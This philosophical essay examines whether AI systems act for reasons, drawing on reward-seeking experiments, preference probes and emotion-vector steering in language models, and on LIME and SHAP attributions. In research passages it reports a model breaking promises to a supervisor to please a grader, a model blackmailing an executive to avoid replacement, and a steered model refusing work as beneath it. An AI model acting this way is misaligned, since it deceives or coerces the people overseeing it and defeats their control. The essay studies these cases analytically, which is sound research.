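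Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, defends the opposite view, that the reward function, the rule that assigns rewards, fixes what matters to the agent. If it rewards cheese and not grapes, the agent might choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but it can't do so knowingly and competently. Sripada infers that such agents are never truly responsible for what they do, because they can't change the reward function by learning.

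This view fits a system that keeps learning from the same reward function throughout its life, as people may do, but it fits a deployed robot badly. When the reward for early arrivals falls from 10 to 6, Sripada would have to say that the action-value learner has acquired a new aim and pursues it without knowing it, even though nothing in the robot has changed and nothing connects it to the new reward value. It is simpler to say that the reward function is a standard for judging the robot, and that the robot's aims are whatever training produced in it.

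de Font Reaulx suggests a position between these, on which rewards are evidence about what is valuable and are not themselves the target. Other evidence can then change a desire too. Someone who wants a doughnut reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less, without having to eat one and regret it. This is close to what happens when an engineer updates the planner's table.

Turner's argument establishes that reward doesn't automatically become a system's goal, but not that it never does. Reward is more likely to become the goal of a language model, because the model has read about rewards and graders before its reward training begins. If it has thoughts about what will score well, training can strengthen those thoughts along with its others. Turner noted in the essay that he had not yet analysed such models. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that seeking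 reward, following a patchwork of learned habits and pursuing some almost arbitrary long-term goal can all produce behaviour that training favours, so success in training doesn't show which of these a system is doing.

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, devised an experiment to measure reward-seeking, which they define as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores or monitors the model's answers. Stating the grader's preferences in a prompt works poorly because models can distrust prompts, so the researchers instead trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a certain style of code and that users or developers prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences.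 A model that aimed only to please its users would use their preferred style in both cases. The researchers measured how much more often a given style appeared in the code of the copy whose documents implied that graders reward it than in the code of the other copy.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research, 2026) applies this method to several stages of a training run for o3, an older OpenAI model, before any safety training. Later stages sided with the grader more. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a tool that it turned out to need. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said that graders reward finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when they said that graders reward honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively.

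This works much like the test at the gate. The researchers changed what the model believed about the grader without rewarding it for keeping or breaking promises, and its behaviour changed to match. That is good evidence that the late version treated the grader's preference as a reason, and much stronger evidence than the fact that OpenAI had trained it by reward. It doesn't show that the model wanted reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might care about the grader's approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself, and their measure doesn't distinguish the two motives.

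## Testing language models for states that work as evaluations

Gemma-3-27B, a freely downloadable language model from Google, normally picks a competition maths problem over a request for help with bribery. It may have an internal state that presents the maths problem as the better option. Or it may only register that one option is maths and have a habit, left by training, of picking maths, much as Quinn's man has a habit of turning on radios. Unlike the planner at the depot gate, a language model has no table of values that an engineer could open and read, so researchers have to look for an evaluation among the thousands of numbers that the network computes for every word it reads.

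### What an experiment has to show

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, define an evaluative representation as a representation of how favourable something is to the model in its current context. Representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. Researchers can test whether a state meets both conditions set by Butlin, who supervised the work, which are that it tracks a thing's value and motivates a response to that thing.

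To test whether a state tracks how good each option is for the model, researchers need a measure of that value, and they usually take it from the model's own choices. This risks circularity, because a state that correlates with the choices could record a decision the network has already made. So researchers also have to alter the state before the decision and see whether the choice changes.

The state must also predict choices among options that were not used to find it. At each step, Gemma's internal state at a given layer is a list of 5,376 numbers. With that many numbers, an unrestricted formula can reproduce any 4,000 scores exactly, even random ones.

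Finally, researchers have to rule out states that only resemble evaluations. A network could represent the words "good" and "bad", or what someone else would prefer, just as a wine waiter can tell which bottle a customer will like without wanting it himself. Language models have some knowledge of other people's preferences. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports that a simple probe of a model's internal states picked the reply people preferred in about 61 per cent of new pairs, where guessing would get 50. The best control is to keep the option the same and change only what the model favours. A state that represents the option's subject or general popularity should then stay the same.

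### Consistent choices

An internal state can track a model's ranking of options only if the model has such a ranking. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for rankings in 23 language models. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the first option.

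They then fitted a model in which the value of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the number is 1, and the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If no means and variances fit the choices well, the model has no steady ranking.

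Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent.

So these models weren't answering at random, but consistency is weak evidence of evaluation. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out, coherence alone is not informative. For example, a model that always chose the longer description would have no cycles in its choices. The models may also be less consistent than random triples suggest. *Incoherent Values?* varies options systematically, which can reveal cycles such as preferring an improved version of A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A. It concludes that language models are still some way from being fully coherent.

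Preferences that a model states in a questionnaire may have no effect elsewhere. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* found coherent preferences in every model tested, but treats whether they act as incentives as a separate question. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) add in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that earlier studies typically told models how to act, so nobody could tell whether the models were acting on preferences or following instructions. A model's choice between tasks is better evidence than its questionnaire answers if it then has to do the task it chose.

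### A direction that predicts and changes choices

Gilg and colleagues measured choices of this kind. They drew 6,000 tasks from sources that included real conversations, competition maths and harmful requests, showed the model two tasks at a time, and had it carry out whichever it picked. They then used the same kind of statistical model as Mazeika and colleagues to turn the choices into a score for each task.

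Next the researchers showed the model each task on its own and recorded its internal state at the end of the prompt. They used 4,000 of the tasks to fit a linear probe, which estimates a task's score by multiplying each number in the state by its own fixed weight and adding the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible states, and the researchers call this direction the preference vector.

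On new tasks, the probe's estimates correlated with Gemma's scores at 0.87, where 1 would be perfect. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the fitting and tested the probe on it, the correlation was 0.83. For a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the figures were 0.94 and 0.87. As a control, they fitted another probe to the output of a text encoder, a program that represents what a text is about but makes no choices. This probe did worse, especially on topics left out of the fitting.

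They then changed what the model favoured by adding a sentence such as "you adore cheese" or its opposite. The changes in the probe's scores for cheese tasks correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices. To make the preferences conflict, they told the model that it loved cheese and found maths tedious, or the reverse, and offered it maths problems about cheese. The correlation was then 0.88.

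In the subtlest test, the model read a ten-sentence biography of the character it was to play. Two versions differed only in whether one sentence said the character was fascinated or bored by a subject, such as talks on AI. When 50 tasks were ranked by the change in the probe's score between versions, the task on that subject came first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Both versions mention the subject, so a probe that only detected its mention would have failed.

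To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added a multiple of it to Gemma's internal state at the words of one task in a pair, and subtracted the same amount at the words of the other. Over 150 pairs, the probability that Gemma chose a given task rose from about 1 per cent with the largest subtraction at that task's words to about 99 per cent with the largest addition. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The researchers intervened before Gemma had begun to answer, so the vector isn't just a record of a finished decision.

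The effect depends heavily on where in the network researchers intervene. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the project, describes a shift of only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where Gemma's choices were already split. The researchers got the larger figure after searching for the layer where steering worked best.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

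Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic used a different method to find states that affect preferences. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt a given emotion, and repeated this for 171 emotions. They averaged the model's internal states over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average for all the emotions. They call the result an emotion vector.

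They then asked Claude to choose between 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation for "hostile" was −0.74.

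Adding the "blissful" vector at the words describing half of the activities raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that wins half its comparisons would win about 77 per cent after a gain of 212 and about 15 per cent after a loss of 303. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that correlated most strongly with preference also changed it most. The vectors came from stories about characters' feelings, so they had not been fitted to the choices they predicted.

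Sofroniew and colleagues also checked that the vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the dose is 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the "terrified" vector is much more active in the network's later layers, although the user sounds just as cheerful. Similarly, early layers respond to an emotion word even when the user says they are not feeling that emotion, but in later layers the response drops to almost nothing.

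The study's best-known result comes from a test scenario in which an early version of the model learns from company emails that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 per cent, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero.

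This explains the blackmail much as rage might explain why Jill killed Jim. It doesn't identify anything the model treated as a reason for blackmail. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common, so the effect isn't simply that blackmail looked better or worse to the model. The experiment with activities is more relevant to reasons explanations, because the researchers applied the vector to particular options and the model's choices between those options changed.

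### Words, truth and success

Other studies show how easily something else can be mistaken for an evaluation. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) had Gemma-2-9B choose 1, 2 or 3 and told it that the number it chose would be its score. When the prompt added that choosing 3 would cause pain, the model almost never chose 3. From the first layers onwards, a probe could perfectly separate prompts that mentioned pain from those that mentioned pleasure. But a program that only counted words and word pairs could do much of this too, so the early layers may represent no more than the word "pain". Bianco and Shiller also fitted and scored their probes on the same prompts. Adding the direction from pain to pleasure to the model's activations at a later layer changed how strongly it favoured 2 over 3, which is better evidence of an evaluation.

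An internal state that represents agreement can look like one that represents approval. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported 175 value statements, for example that abortion should be legal. The model's internal states varied most along one direction, and their position along it correlated with the model's answers at 0.89. Steering along this direction changed the model's choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana". However, the direction also lined up almost perfectly with one that separated true from false statements about the alphabet. When the researchers pushed the model towards a wrong answer, it made up support for it, saying that "i" comes before "h" to conclude that "ice" comes before "house". The direction may therefore represent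 something closer to "yes" than to "good", and a model can agree that a task is harmful without being any more inclined to do it.

Gilg's preference vector could have the same fault, because it also gives true statements higher scores than false ones. When the researchers told Gemma to play a compulsive liar, the scores reversed, as expected if the vector tracks what the character prefers to say. But the text encoder's scores also reversed under an instruction to lie, so the wording of the prompt might explain the change.

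Comparing harmful and harmless tasks is a better control. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and supplied replies that carried out each request. By default, the probe scored the harmful exchanges an average of 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones. When Gemma played an evil character, the probe scored them 1.15 points higher, while the text encoder still scored the same harmful exchanges lower. This is good evidence that the vector doesn't just represent harmfulness, but the gap reversed in only one case. In Qwen, and in Gemma before the reply, it only shrank.

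A state can also track success. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies "value neurons" whose activity correlates with reward. When the researchers switched them off, the model reasoned less well, while switching off neurons that matter for predicting the next word had no such effect. The paper treats these interventions as preliminary. Even if the results hold up, they would show that the model needs these neurons to reason well, but not whether it uses them to favour one option over another.

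### The network's evaluation or the character's

In his 2026 talk, Butlin says that Gilg's finding "appears to be more an effect of persona modelling than RL post-training". A persona is a character that a language model portrays. Much of the text that a model learns to predict is by or about people, and the model predicts this text better if it keeps track of what those people want. On this view, the helpful assistant that users talk to is another character, and the model uses the same mechanisms to represent what the assistant wants.

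There is some evidence that training a model as an assistant adjusts evaluations that were already there, as Han, Chalmers and Izmailov also suggest. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a probe on Gemma before this training predicted the finished model's scores on left-out topics with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.82 for the finished model and 0.35 for a text encoder. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's preferences before and after this training were highly correlated, except that the finished model was less willing to do unsafe or misaligned things.

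But the early states in Gemma might not have been evaluations yet. An animal could have a state that tracks whether an action leads to food. This state would correlate with how good the action is for the animal, but it would only describe what the action does. It would become an evaluation only once it started to drive choices. Nobody has shown that the early states drove Gemma's choices.

Gilg and colleagues compared the default assistant with six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character. The probe fitted to the assistant predicted every other character's choices better than the assistant's own preferences did. The evil character's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's preferences and at 0.24 with the probe's estimates. Steering with the assistant's preference vector also changed the choices of all six characters. On average, it moved the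 probability that a character chose a given task from about 5 to 95 per cent, and the evil character chose harmless tasks when the researchers steered it towards them.

However, the characters only partly share this representation. The earlier report found a correlation of −0.16 for the same evil character. When the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist instead of asking it to play one, a probe fitted to the assistant was almost useless for predicting the sadist's preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* described the representation as "largely shared across personas" in an abstract for the ICML conference, while the later version says that some preference information transfers.

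The preferences the vector represents change with the character, so several characters using the same vector is not enough to show that the evaluation belongs to the network. Gilg and colleagues looked for a fixed set of preferences underneath all the characters and found no clear sign of one.

An actor playing Othello pretends to kill Desdemona because the script calls for it, not because he thinks she has been unfaithful. If the scenery caught fire, he would act on his own reasons instead of Othello's. Researchers have found no such separate set of preferences in Gemma. The preferences of the character it plays are the only ones known to explain why it picked the maths problem.

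A tester needs to check that a state affects what the system does, and not only what it depicts. Othello's reasons arguably explain nothing real, since nobody dies, and the same is true when a model writes a story about a jealous husband. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same emotion vectors respond to any character's emotions, so a vector for jealousy would presumably be active although the model itself had no rival. But when the model plays an assistant, the assistant's choices have real effects, because the code it decides to write gets written. Sofroniew and colleagues make a similar reply to people who dismiss such states as "just" character simulation.

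A reasons explanation has to specify the agent closely enough to be true, but it doesn't require a general theory of whether networks or characters have minds. "Gemma chose the maths because it likes problems with a definite answer" may be true when Gemma plays the mathematician and false when it plays the slacker. This fits Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation produces a separate agent. Whose reason it was matters more when someone wants to rely on that reason later, because a new prompt can replace the character.

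### The sceptical case

A sceptic can point out that a one-sentence prompt changes what a model prefers. Without such a prompt, Gemma's preferences are steady, with correlations of 0.94 between repeated measurements in the earlier report. But under prompts that gave it new tastes, its preferences correlated at only 0.11 with the original ones. Perhaps the preference vector only represents how far a task complies with the prompt.

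Gilg and colleagues have good replies to this. They fitted the probe without any persona prompt, and they could steer the evil character towards harmless tasks, against its instructions. In open conversation, strong positive steering made the ordinary assistant turn down work as beneath it, which is hard to explain as compliance. Even if the preferences are shallow, as a sceptic can still say, they can explain the choices a model makes while they last. Similarly, someone who takes up a hobby on a whim and drops it a week later did have a reason for buying the equipment.

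Another objection is that a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this kind of decoding merely correlational and say that showing a causal link requires an intervention. Qwen's preferences were easier to read than Gemma's, but steering moved its choices by about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma, and much stronger steering didn't increase the effect. The pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen sends each word through only some of its components, which may make steering less effective. Still, no one has shown that the state the probe reads in Qwen affects its choices.

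A steering push that is too strong may break a system instead of revealing how it works. Gilg and colleagues limited their pushes to a range in which Gemma still wrote coherently, though they chose the limit after seeing some of the results. The random pushes also help address this worry, because damage alone should not make Gemma reliably choose the favoured task.

The most serious difficulty is that Gemma made the same choices 98 to 99 per cent of the time when the researchers subtracted the part of its internal states that lay along the preference vector. Removing a random direction made more difference. Steering therefore shows that the vector can control Gemma's choices, but not that it normally does. Similarly, an engineer could turn the delivery robot by shoving it, but she wouldn't learn from that how it usually picks a route.

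Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many directions, so the others compensate when one is removed. They found other directions that predicted scores on familiar topics. They also copied Gemma's internal state at the end of the prompt into a run with the same two tasks in the opposite order, and its choice flipped about 57 per cent of the time. So the states Gemma produces by itself at that point do carry its choice, although part of that information is just which position to pick. To answer the sceptic properly, researchers would need to remove several of these directions at once and show that Gemma then stops choosing by its preferences.

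### How the evidence fits the weaker standards

The evidence best fits the standard of interpretation. Many language models make choices that a ranking predicts well, and in Gemma and Qwen the predictions extend to topics the researchers had left out. These studies also cover preferences, which Smolin and Wilder's experiment on belief did not. The preferences stay reasonably steady when a single character makes one choice at a time, but these experiments don't test whether they stay steady through a long task.

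Gemma's preference vector and Claude's emotion vectors are good candidates for Davidson's pro-attitudes, since they track what the model favours and can change its choices. But in the main experiments, the models chose directly between tasks or activities. No one raised or lowered the value of an outcome to see whether the model would choose different means, the way the engineer changed the planner's figure for early arrivals.

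The same states come close to being appearances of goodness, though Gemma's vector may not be what normally drives its choices. It also isn't known whether an option still looks good to a model after the model has worked out that it isn't good. None of these studies tests for experience, which appearances may require.

It is harder to tell from this evidence whether a model treats a consideration as a reason, because a score for a whole task doesn't show which features of the task produced it. The 5 that the action-value learner stores for turning right has the same limitation. The biographies provide some evidence, since a single sentence about an interest raised the score of the matching task. The maths problems about cheese suggest that Gemma weighs one interest against another. The evidence doesn't include a test in which something undercuts the consideration. Suppose a model puts a user's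 maths problem ahead of another task because the user has an exam tomorrow. If the user then mentions that the school has cancelled the exam, the score for the maths should fall and the model's choice should change with it.

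## Deciding whether a feature attribution gives the system's reason

A single score for a task or an applicant doesn't show which considerations produced it. Feature attributions seem to identify them, and Herbert will probably read the largest negative number on April's list as the software's reason for marking her down. Whether he is right depends on what the numbers measure, so it helps to know how a program calculates them.

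### How LIME and SHAP compute their numbers

Marco Ribeiro and two colleagues introduced LIME in 2016. The name is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME treats the system as a black box and needs only its inputs and outputs. To explain April's score, a program takes these steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of her application, each with some features removed or changed.
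2. It runs the ranking software on every copy and records the scores.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles April's real application.
4. It finds the simple formula that best fits the weighted scores.

The formula has the form

g(z) = c + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …

where zᵢ is 1 if a copy keeps feature i and 0 if it doesn't. If f(z) is the software's score for a copy and w(z) is the copy's weight, the program chooses c and the a's to make the sum of w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² over all the copies as small as possible. The a's are the attributions. Each is roughly the number of points that a feature adds to applications like April's. The program usually allows only a few features to have a number other than 0, which keeps the list short. For a medical system, the result might be "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu", an example that Peters (2022), in *Explainable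 AI lacks regulative reasons*, takes from LIME's developers.

Babic and colleagues call this a rationalisation. Suppose a bank's software refuses Steve a loan. LIME's formula for Steve also gives a refusal, but its formula for Stacey, another applicant, has different numbers, because a straight line that touches a curve at one point can't follow it everywhere. This difference doesn't show that the numbers aren't reasons. People also give one consideration different weights in different cases, as when a recruiter values a foreign language for a post abroad and ignores it for a post at home. The problem is that Steve's formula leaves out whatever makes his case different from Stacey's.

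SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Imagine showing April's features to the software one at a time. Each new feature moves the score, but how far it moves the score may depend on which features came earlier. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its effect over every possible order. With n features, it is

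φᵢ = the sum, over all sets S of other features, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where v(S) is the score when the software has only the features in S, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. With 20 features, there are more than a million sets to try, so SHAP estimates the values instead of computing them all.

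Most software can't run with some of its inputs blank, so the program fills each gap with values from other applicants and averages the scores. The attributions therefore depend on who those applicants are. Suppose a degree from Yale adds 4 points to anyone's score. April's attribution for Yale is about 4 if hardly any other applicants went there and 2 if half of them did, although the software treats Yale the same way in both cases.

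### Yale and the bribe

Baum and colleagues complicate April's case by supposing that Yale accepted her after her mother bribed the university. The software treats the bribe as a disabler, a fact that stops another fact from being a reason, so Yale no longer counts in April's favour. It also treats the bribe as a reason against hiring her, because the bribe suggests a lack of integrity. Herbert, whom they now describe as a man of low moral character, agrees that Yale no longer counts. But he thinks the bribe is a reason to hire her, since it shows that she comes from a rich and well-connected family.

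The following scores are invented. Suppose the ranking depends only on these two facts, neither is true of any other applicant, and an applicant with neither scores 0. One system cancels Yale's value when there was a bribe. The other gives each fact a fixed number of points and adds them up. "Bribe only" describes an applicant whose mother bribed Yale but who went to another university.

| | Cancelling system | Adding system |
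|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0 | 0 |
| Yale only | +4 | +2 |
| Bribe only | −2 | −4 |
| Both, as in April's case | −2 | −2 |
| Shapley value of Yale | +2 | +2 |
| Shapley value of the bribe | −4 | −4 |

In the cancelling system, Yale adds 4 points if it comes first and 0 if the software already has the bribe, so its Shapley value is (4 + 0) / 2 = 2. The bribe takes off 2 points if it comes first and 6 if Yale does, because the score then drops from +4 to −2. Its Shapley value is therefore (−2 − 6) / 2 = −4. In the adding system, the order makes no difference, so each feature's Shapley value is its fixed number of points.

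Herbert would get the same list from either system, and he would probably conclude that Yale raised April's score. In the cancelling system it didn't, since she would have scored −2 without Yale too. The bribe's −4 is also misleading, because it combines the 2 points that the bribe takes off by itself with half of the 4 points for Yale that it cancels. Herbert therefore can't tell from the numbers which facts favour what.

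LIME does no better. If it gives all four versions of the application equal weight, its numbers for the cancelling system are also +2 for Yale and −4 for the bribe. If each missing feature halves a version's weight, they become about +1.3 and −4.7, and if it cuts the weight to a tenth, about +0.4 and −5.6. As LIME concentrates on applications closer to April's, Yale's number approaches 0, which is what Yale contributes in her case. But Herbert then couldn't tell whether the software cancelled Yale's value because of the bribe or never valued Yale at all.

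Baum and colleagues make a similar point about counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different result. Herbert might learn that the software would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale. This counterfactual is true of both systems if they recommend anyone who scores above 0. It shows that the bribe mattered, but not whether the bribe was a reason against April, a disabler or both.

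Herbert could distinguish the two systems by removing Yale from April's application and leaving the bribe in. The cancelling system would still give her −2, but the adding system would give her −4.

Even the full set of scores is compatible with another interpretation. Perhaps Yale always earns 4 points, while a bribe costs 2 if the applicant goes elsewhere and 6 if it gets her into Yale, because a successful bribe is worse. This would give the same four scores as a bribe that cancels Yale's value. To tell the two interpretations apart, Herbert could replace April's degree with a better one from Yale, which would earn an honest applicant 6 points. If the bribe cancels whatever Yale is worth, April's score will stay at −2. If Yale still counts and a successful bribe costs 6, her score will rise to 0.

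### Explanations that are good enough for people

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, accepts that methods like LIME leave out much of what a network does, but thinks this is often harmless. If a council bans tall buildings, it is much more useful for residents to hear that the council wants to protect local recreation areas and believes the ban is necessary than to see brain scans of the councillors from around the time of the vote. This explanation is short and helps residents predict what the council will do next. Zerilli argues that when a machine takes over a human official's job, an explanation with these two qualities is often enough for people to judge whether the machine's decisions are justified.

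Zerilli takes the intentional stance towards machines, but concedes that the desires he attributes to them are often trivial. A network that rates prisoners due for parole might have only the goal of assigning risk scores. Its beliefs are more informative. They include the facts in a prisoner's file and generalisations it learned in training, for example that people over 21 whose offence rates above 8 on a ten-point scale are high-risk. A few beliefs can be enough to predict much of what a system does. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, whose study Zerilli cites, could predict the results of a 137-variable risk tool from only the offender's age and number of previous convictions.

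Zerilli's clearest example is a network that learned to tell pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies. Most of the wolf pictures it trained on had snow in the background, and LIME showed that the network was relying on the snow. He interprets this reliance as a belief that snow in a picture indicates a wolf. The explanation is enough for people to dismiss the classification as unjustified, since snow isn't a property of wolves.

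This defends the use of attributions well, but it gives less support for calling them reasons. Zerilli allows that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs or desires would work just as well if it were equally short and predictive. "The output depends on whether there is snow" is short and predictive, and it shows the network's mistake without attributing a belief to the network.

Predicting decisions correctly is also not enough to identify a reason. Suppose Herbert treats the attributions as a formula, adding 2 points for Yale and subtracting 4 for the bribe. If the software shortlists everyone who scores above 0, this formula predicts the cancelling system's decision for all four kinds of applicant, yet it wrongly implies that Yale counted in April's favour. Zerilli could reply that a wider range of cases, such as one with a better Yale degree, would reveal the mistake, but then the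 evidence for a reasons explanation would be those cases and not the attribution.

Zerilli admits that attributions can mislead in other ways. If many features contribute about equally, a short list of them may not predict the model's output well, and a complete list may be too long to understand. An attribution might also cite race when a model actually used age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. Zerilli would still value such an explanation if it predicted the scores. But citing race would be a mistake for someone who wants the system's reason, even if the decisions were discriminatory either way.

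Peters questions the comparison with people. Its defenders often cite choice blindness experiments, in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters then secretly swapped the photographs. Most participants didn't notice and sincerely explained a choice they had not made. If people can be this wrong about why they did something, it may seem unfair to demand complete accuracy from explanations of machines.

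Peters replies that when people give a reason, they often commit themselves to acting in line with it. If Herbert tells his colleagues that he marked April down because she would soon leave, he is more likely to mark down the next applicant who seems set to leave soon. His explanation makes him more predictable partly because he tries to stay consistent with it. LIME's output has no such effect on the ranking software, because LIME is a separate program and doesn't change how the software works.

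Peters claims only that this sometimes makes human decisions more transparent and trustworthy. The argument is about how giving an explanation affects later decisions, so it doesn't establish whether someone acted for the reason they gave. Suppose a participant in the choice-blindness experiment praises the earrings in the swapped photograph and prefers faces with earrings from then on. The earrings still weren't why they picked the original face. Similarly, the software may have had a reason for April's rank even though no explanation of that rank commits it to anything. But Herbert can't assume, as he might with a colleague, that the software will treat the next applicant consistently with the explanation.

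### From an attribution to a reasons explanation

Baum and colleagues argue that software can have motivating reasons, but they claim less for attributions than Zerilli does. They say that LIME's explanations can be good starting points for reasons explanations but are not reasons explanations themselves. If LIME highlights the neck in a picture that a system labelled "giraffe", people can work out that the reason for the label was that the picture showed an animal with a long neck.

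They think a reasons explanation must also say which information counted for or against the recommendation, how strongly it counted, and which information changed how strongly something else counted. To find this out, they suggest building a simpler system that makes roughly the same recommendations for similar applicants and whose reasoning people can follow. They admit that the original system may have no decision process inside it, or one that is inaccessible or too complicated for people to understand. If it has none, they would still generate an explanation by interpreting the system's behaviour.

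A simpler system can make the same recommendations for different reasons. The adding system makes the same decisions as the cancelling system about all four kinds of applicant, but anyone who inferred the cancelling system's reasons from the adding system's would get them wrong. To reveal the original system's reasons, a simpler substitute has to match its recommendations for similar applicants and also respond in the same way when other facts undercut or outweigh a consideration.

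Their definition of reasoning is too weak to guarantee this. It says a system reasons, in a deflationary sense, if it is disposed to reach certain conclusions given certain premises, and a thermostat has that kind of disposition. Their bribe example requires more, because the software there treats one fact as changing what another is worth. The example is closer to the standard of treating a consideration as a reason and is a better guide to what users should look for.

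The functional picture does handle false information well. If the scanning error left the software with a record of two years' experience instead of ten, SHAP might give experience a large negative number. The software's reason, if it has one, is then that April has only two years' experience, which is false. Baum and colleagues call this a disagreement of fact, and Herbert can settle it by checking the CV. They would call his dispute about the bribe a disagreement of relation, because he and the software have the same facts but treat them differently. To settle that, he needs to know what role each fact played, which he can't learn from the attribution.

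### Graff's objection to causal and dispositional accounts

Graff argues against both Zerilli and Baum et al. in the 2025 paper. He divides theories of reasons explanation into two families, one causal or dispositional and the other interpretative, and says that neither justifies reading the output of these methods as a model's reasons.

He objects to the first family that it is unclear how an opaque model's causal or dispositional states could ground a normative attitude. The objection is fair against anyone who infers a reason directly from an attribution. A consideration's effect on a score doesn't show that the system regards it as favouring anything, just as temperature's effect on a thermometer doesn't show that the thermometer regards temperature that way.

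Baum and colleagues could reply that a more structured disposition would be enough. In the bribe case, the software subtracts points for the bribe and also stops counting a degree that would otherwise have helped. Someone who took the degree as evidence of ability would also stop counting it after learning that April had not got her place on merit. On a functional account, responding this way across enough cases could amount to a modest normative attitude.

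Graff could point out how easily a formula can imitate this. If Y is 1 for an applicant who went to Yale, B is 1 for one whose mother paid a bribe, and each is 0 otherwise, the scores of the cancelling system are

score = 4Y − 2B − 4YB

Nobody would say that this line of arithmetic has an attitude to bribery. The last term removes Yale's 4 points when there was a bribe, but does nothing if April faked her degree certificate or copied her dissertation. A system that discounted her degree then too, and restored some credit if told that she had come top in anonymously marked exams, would be much harder to dismiss, because it would be responding to what makes a degree good evidence rather than to one particular combination of inputs.

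Herbert can test for such responses without looking inside the network, so the network's opacity alone doesn't support Graff's conclusion. Graff may still insist that no pattern of responses, however rich, is enough for a normative attitude. But that objection applies to functional accounts of attitudes in general and has little to do with explainable AI.

### Normative why-questions

Graff holds that, on interpretative theories, a reasons explanation should show a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. The explainer should therefore be able to answer normative why-questions about the decision-maker accurately, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. He thinks opaque models and the methods for explaining them don't meet these conditions.

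If a human recruiter turned April down because she would soon leave, someone might ask why that counts against her. One answer could be that he wants to avoid the cost of another search. The answer has to be about the recruiter, not just a true statement about hiring. Zerilli discusses a case that illustrates this, although he uses it for another purpose. A system learns that pneumonia patients who also have asthma are more likely to recover. This is probably because doctors treat them more aggressively. A hospital could give that explanation if asked why asthma counts towards a good prognosis, but it would explain the pattern in the records, not any reason the system had for counting asthma that way. The system may have no information about treatment.

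Baum and colleagues say the software takes the bribe as evidence of a lack of integrity, but they stipulated this in their example. We can't tell from an attribution of −4 whether the software connects bribery with character, with legal risk to the company, or with nothing.

Suppose the software marks people down if they are likely to leave within a year. Herbert could test why by running the same applications for a post that lasts only six months. If the penalty disappears, there is some evidence that the software penalizes early departure because it would leave the post empty again, and he can give that as an answer to the why-question. If the penalty stays the same, it looks more like a pattern carried over from the training data. A single attribution can't distinguish these possibilities, because it concerns one applicant for one post.

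Baum and colleagues could also argue that why-questions have to end somewhere. A clerk may reject a form because it has no signature without knowing why the office requires one. The missing signature is still his reason, even if he can only say that those are the rules when asked why it matters. Graff could reply that the clerk wants to follow the rules, perhaps to keep his job, and that this is a recognisable concern. It is harder to find such a concern in hiring software, since the concern about staff turnover seems to belong to the company. Zerilli's answer is that the software has the goal of assigning scores. That explains why it scores April at all, but not why her leaving early should count against her.

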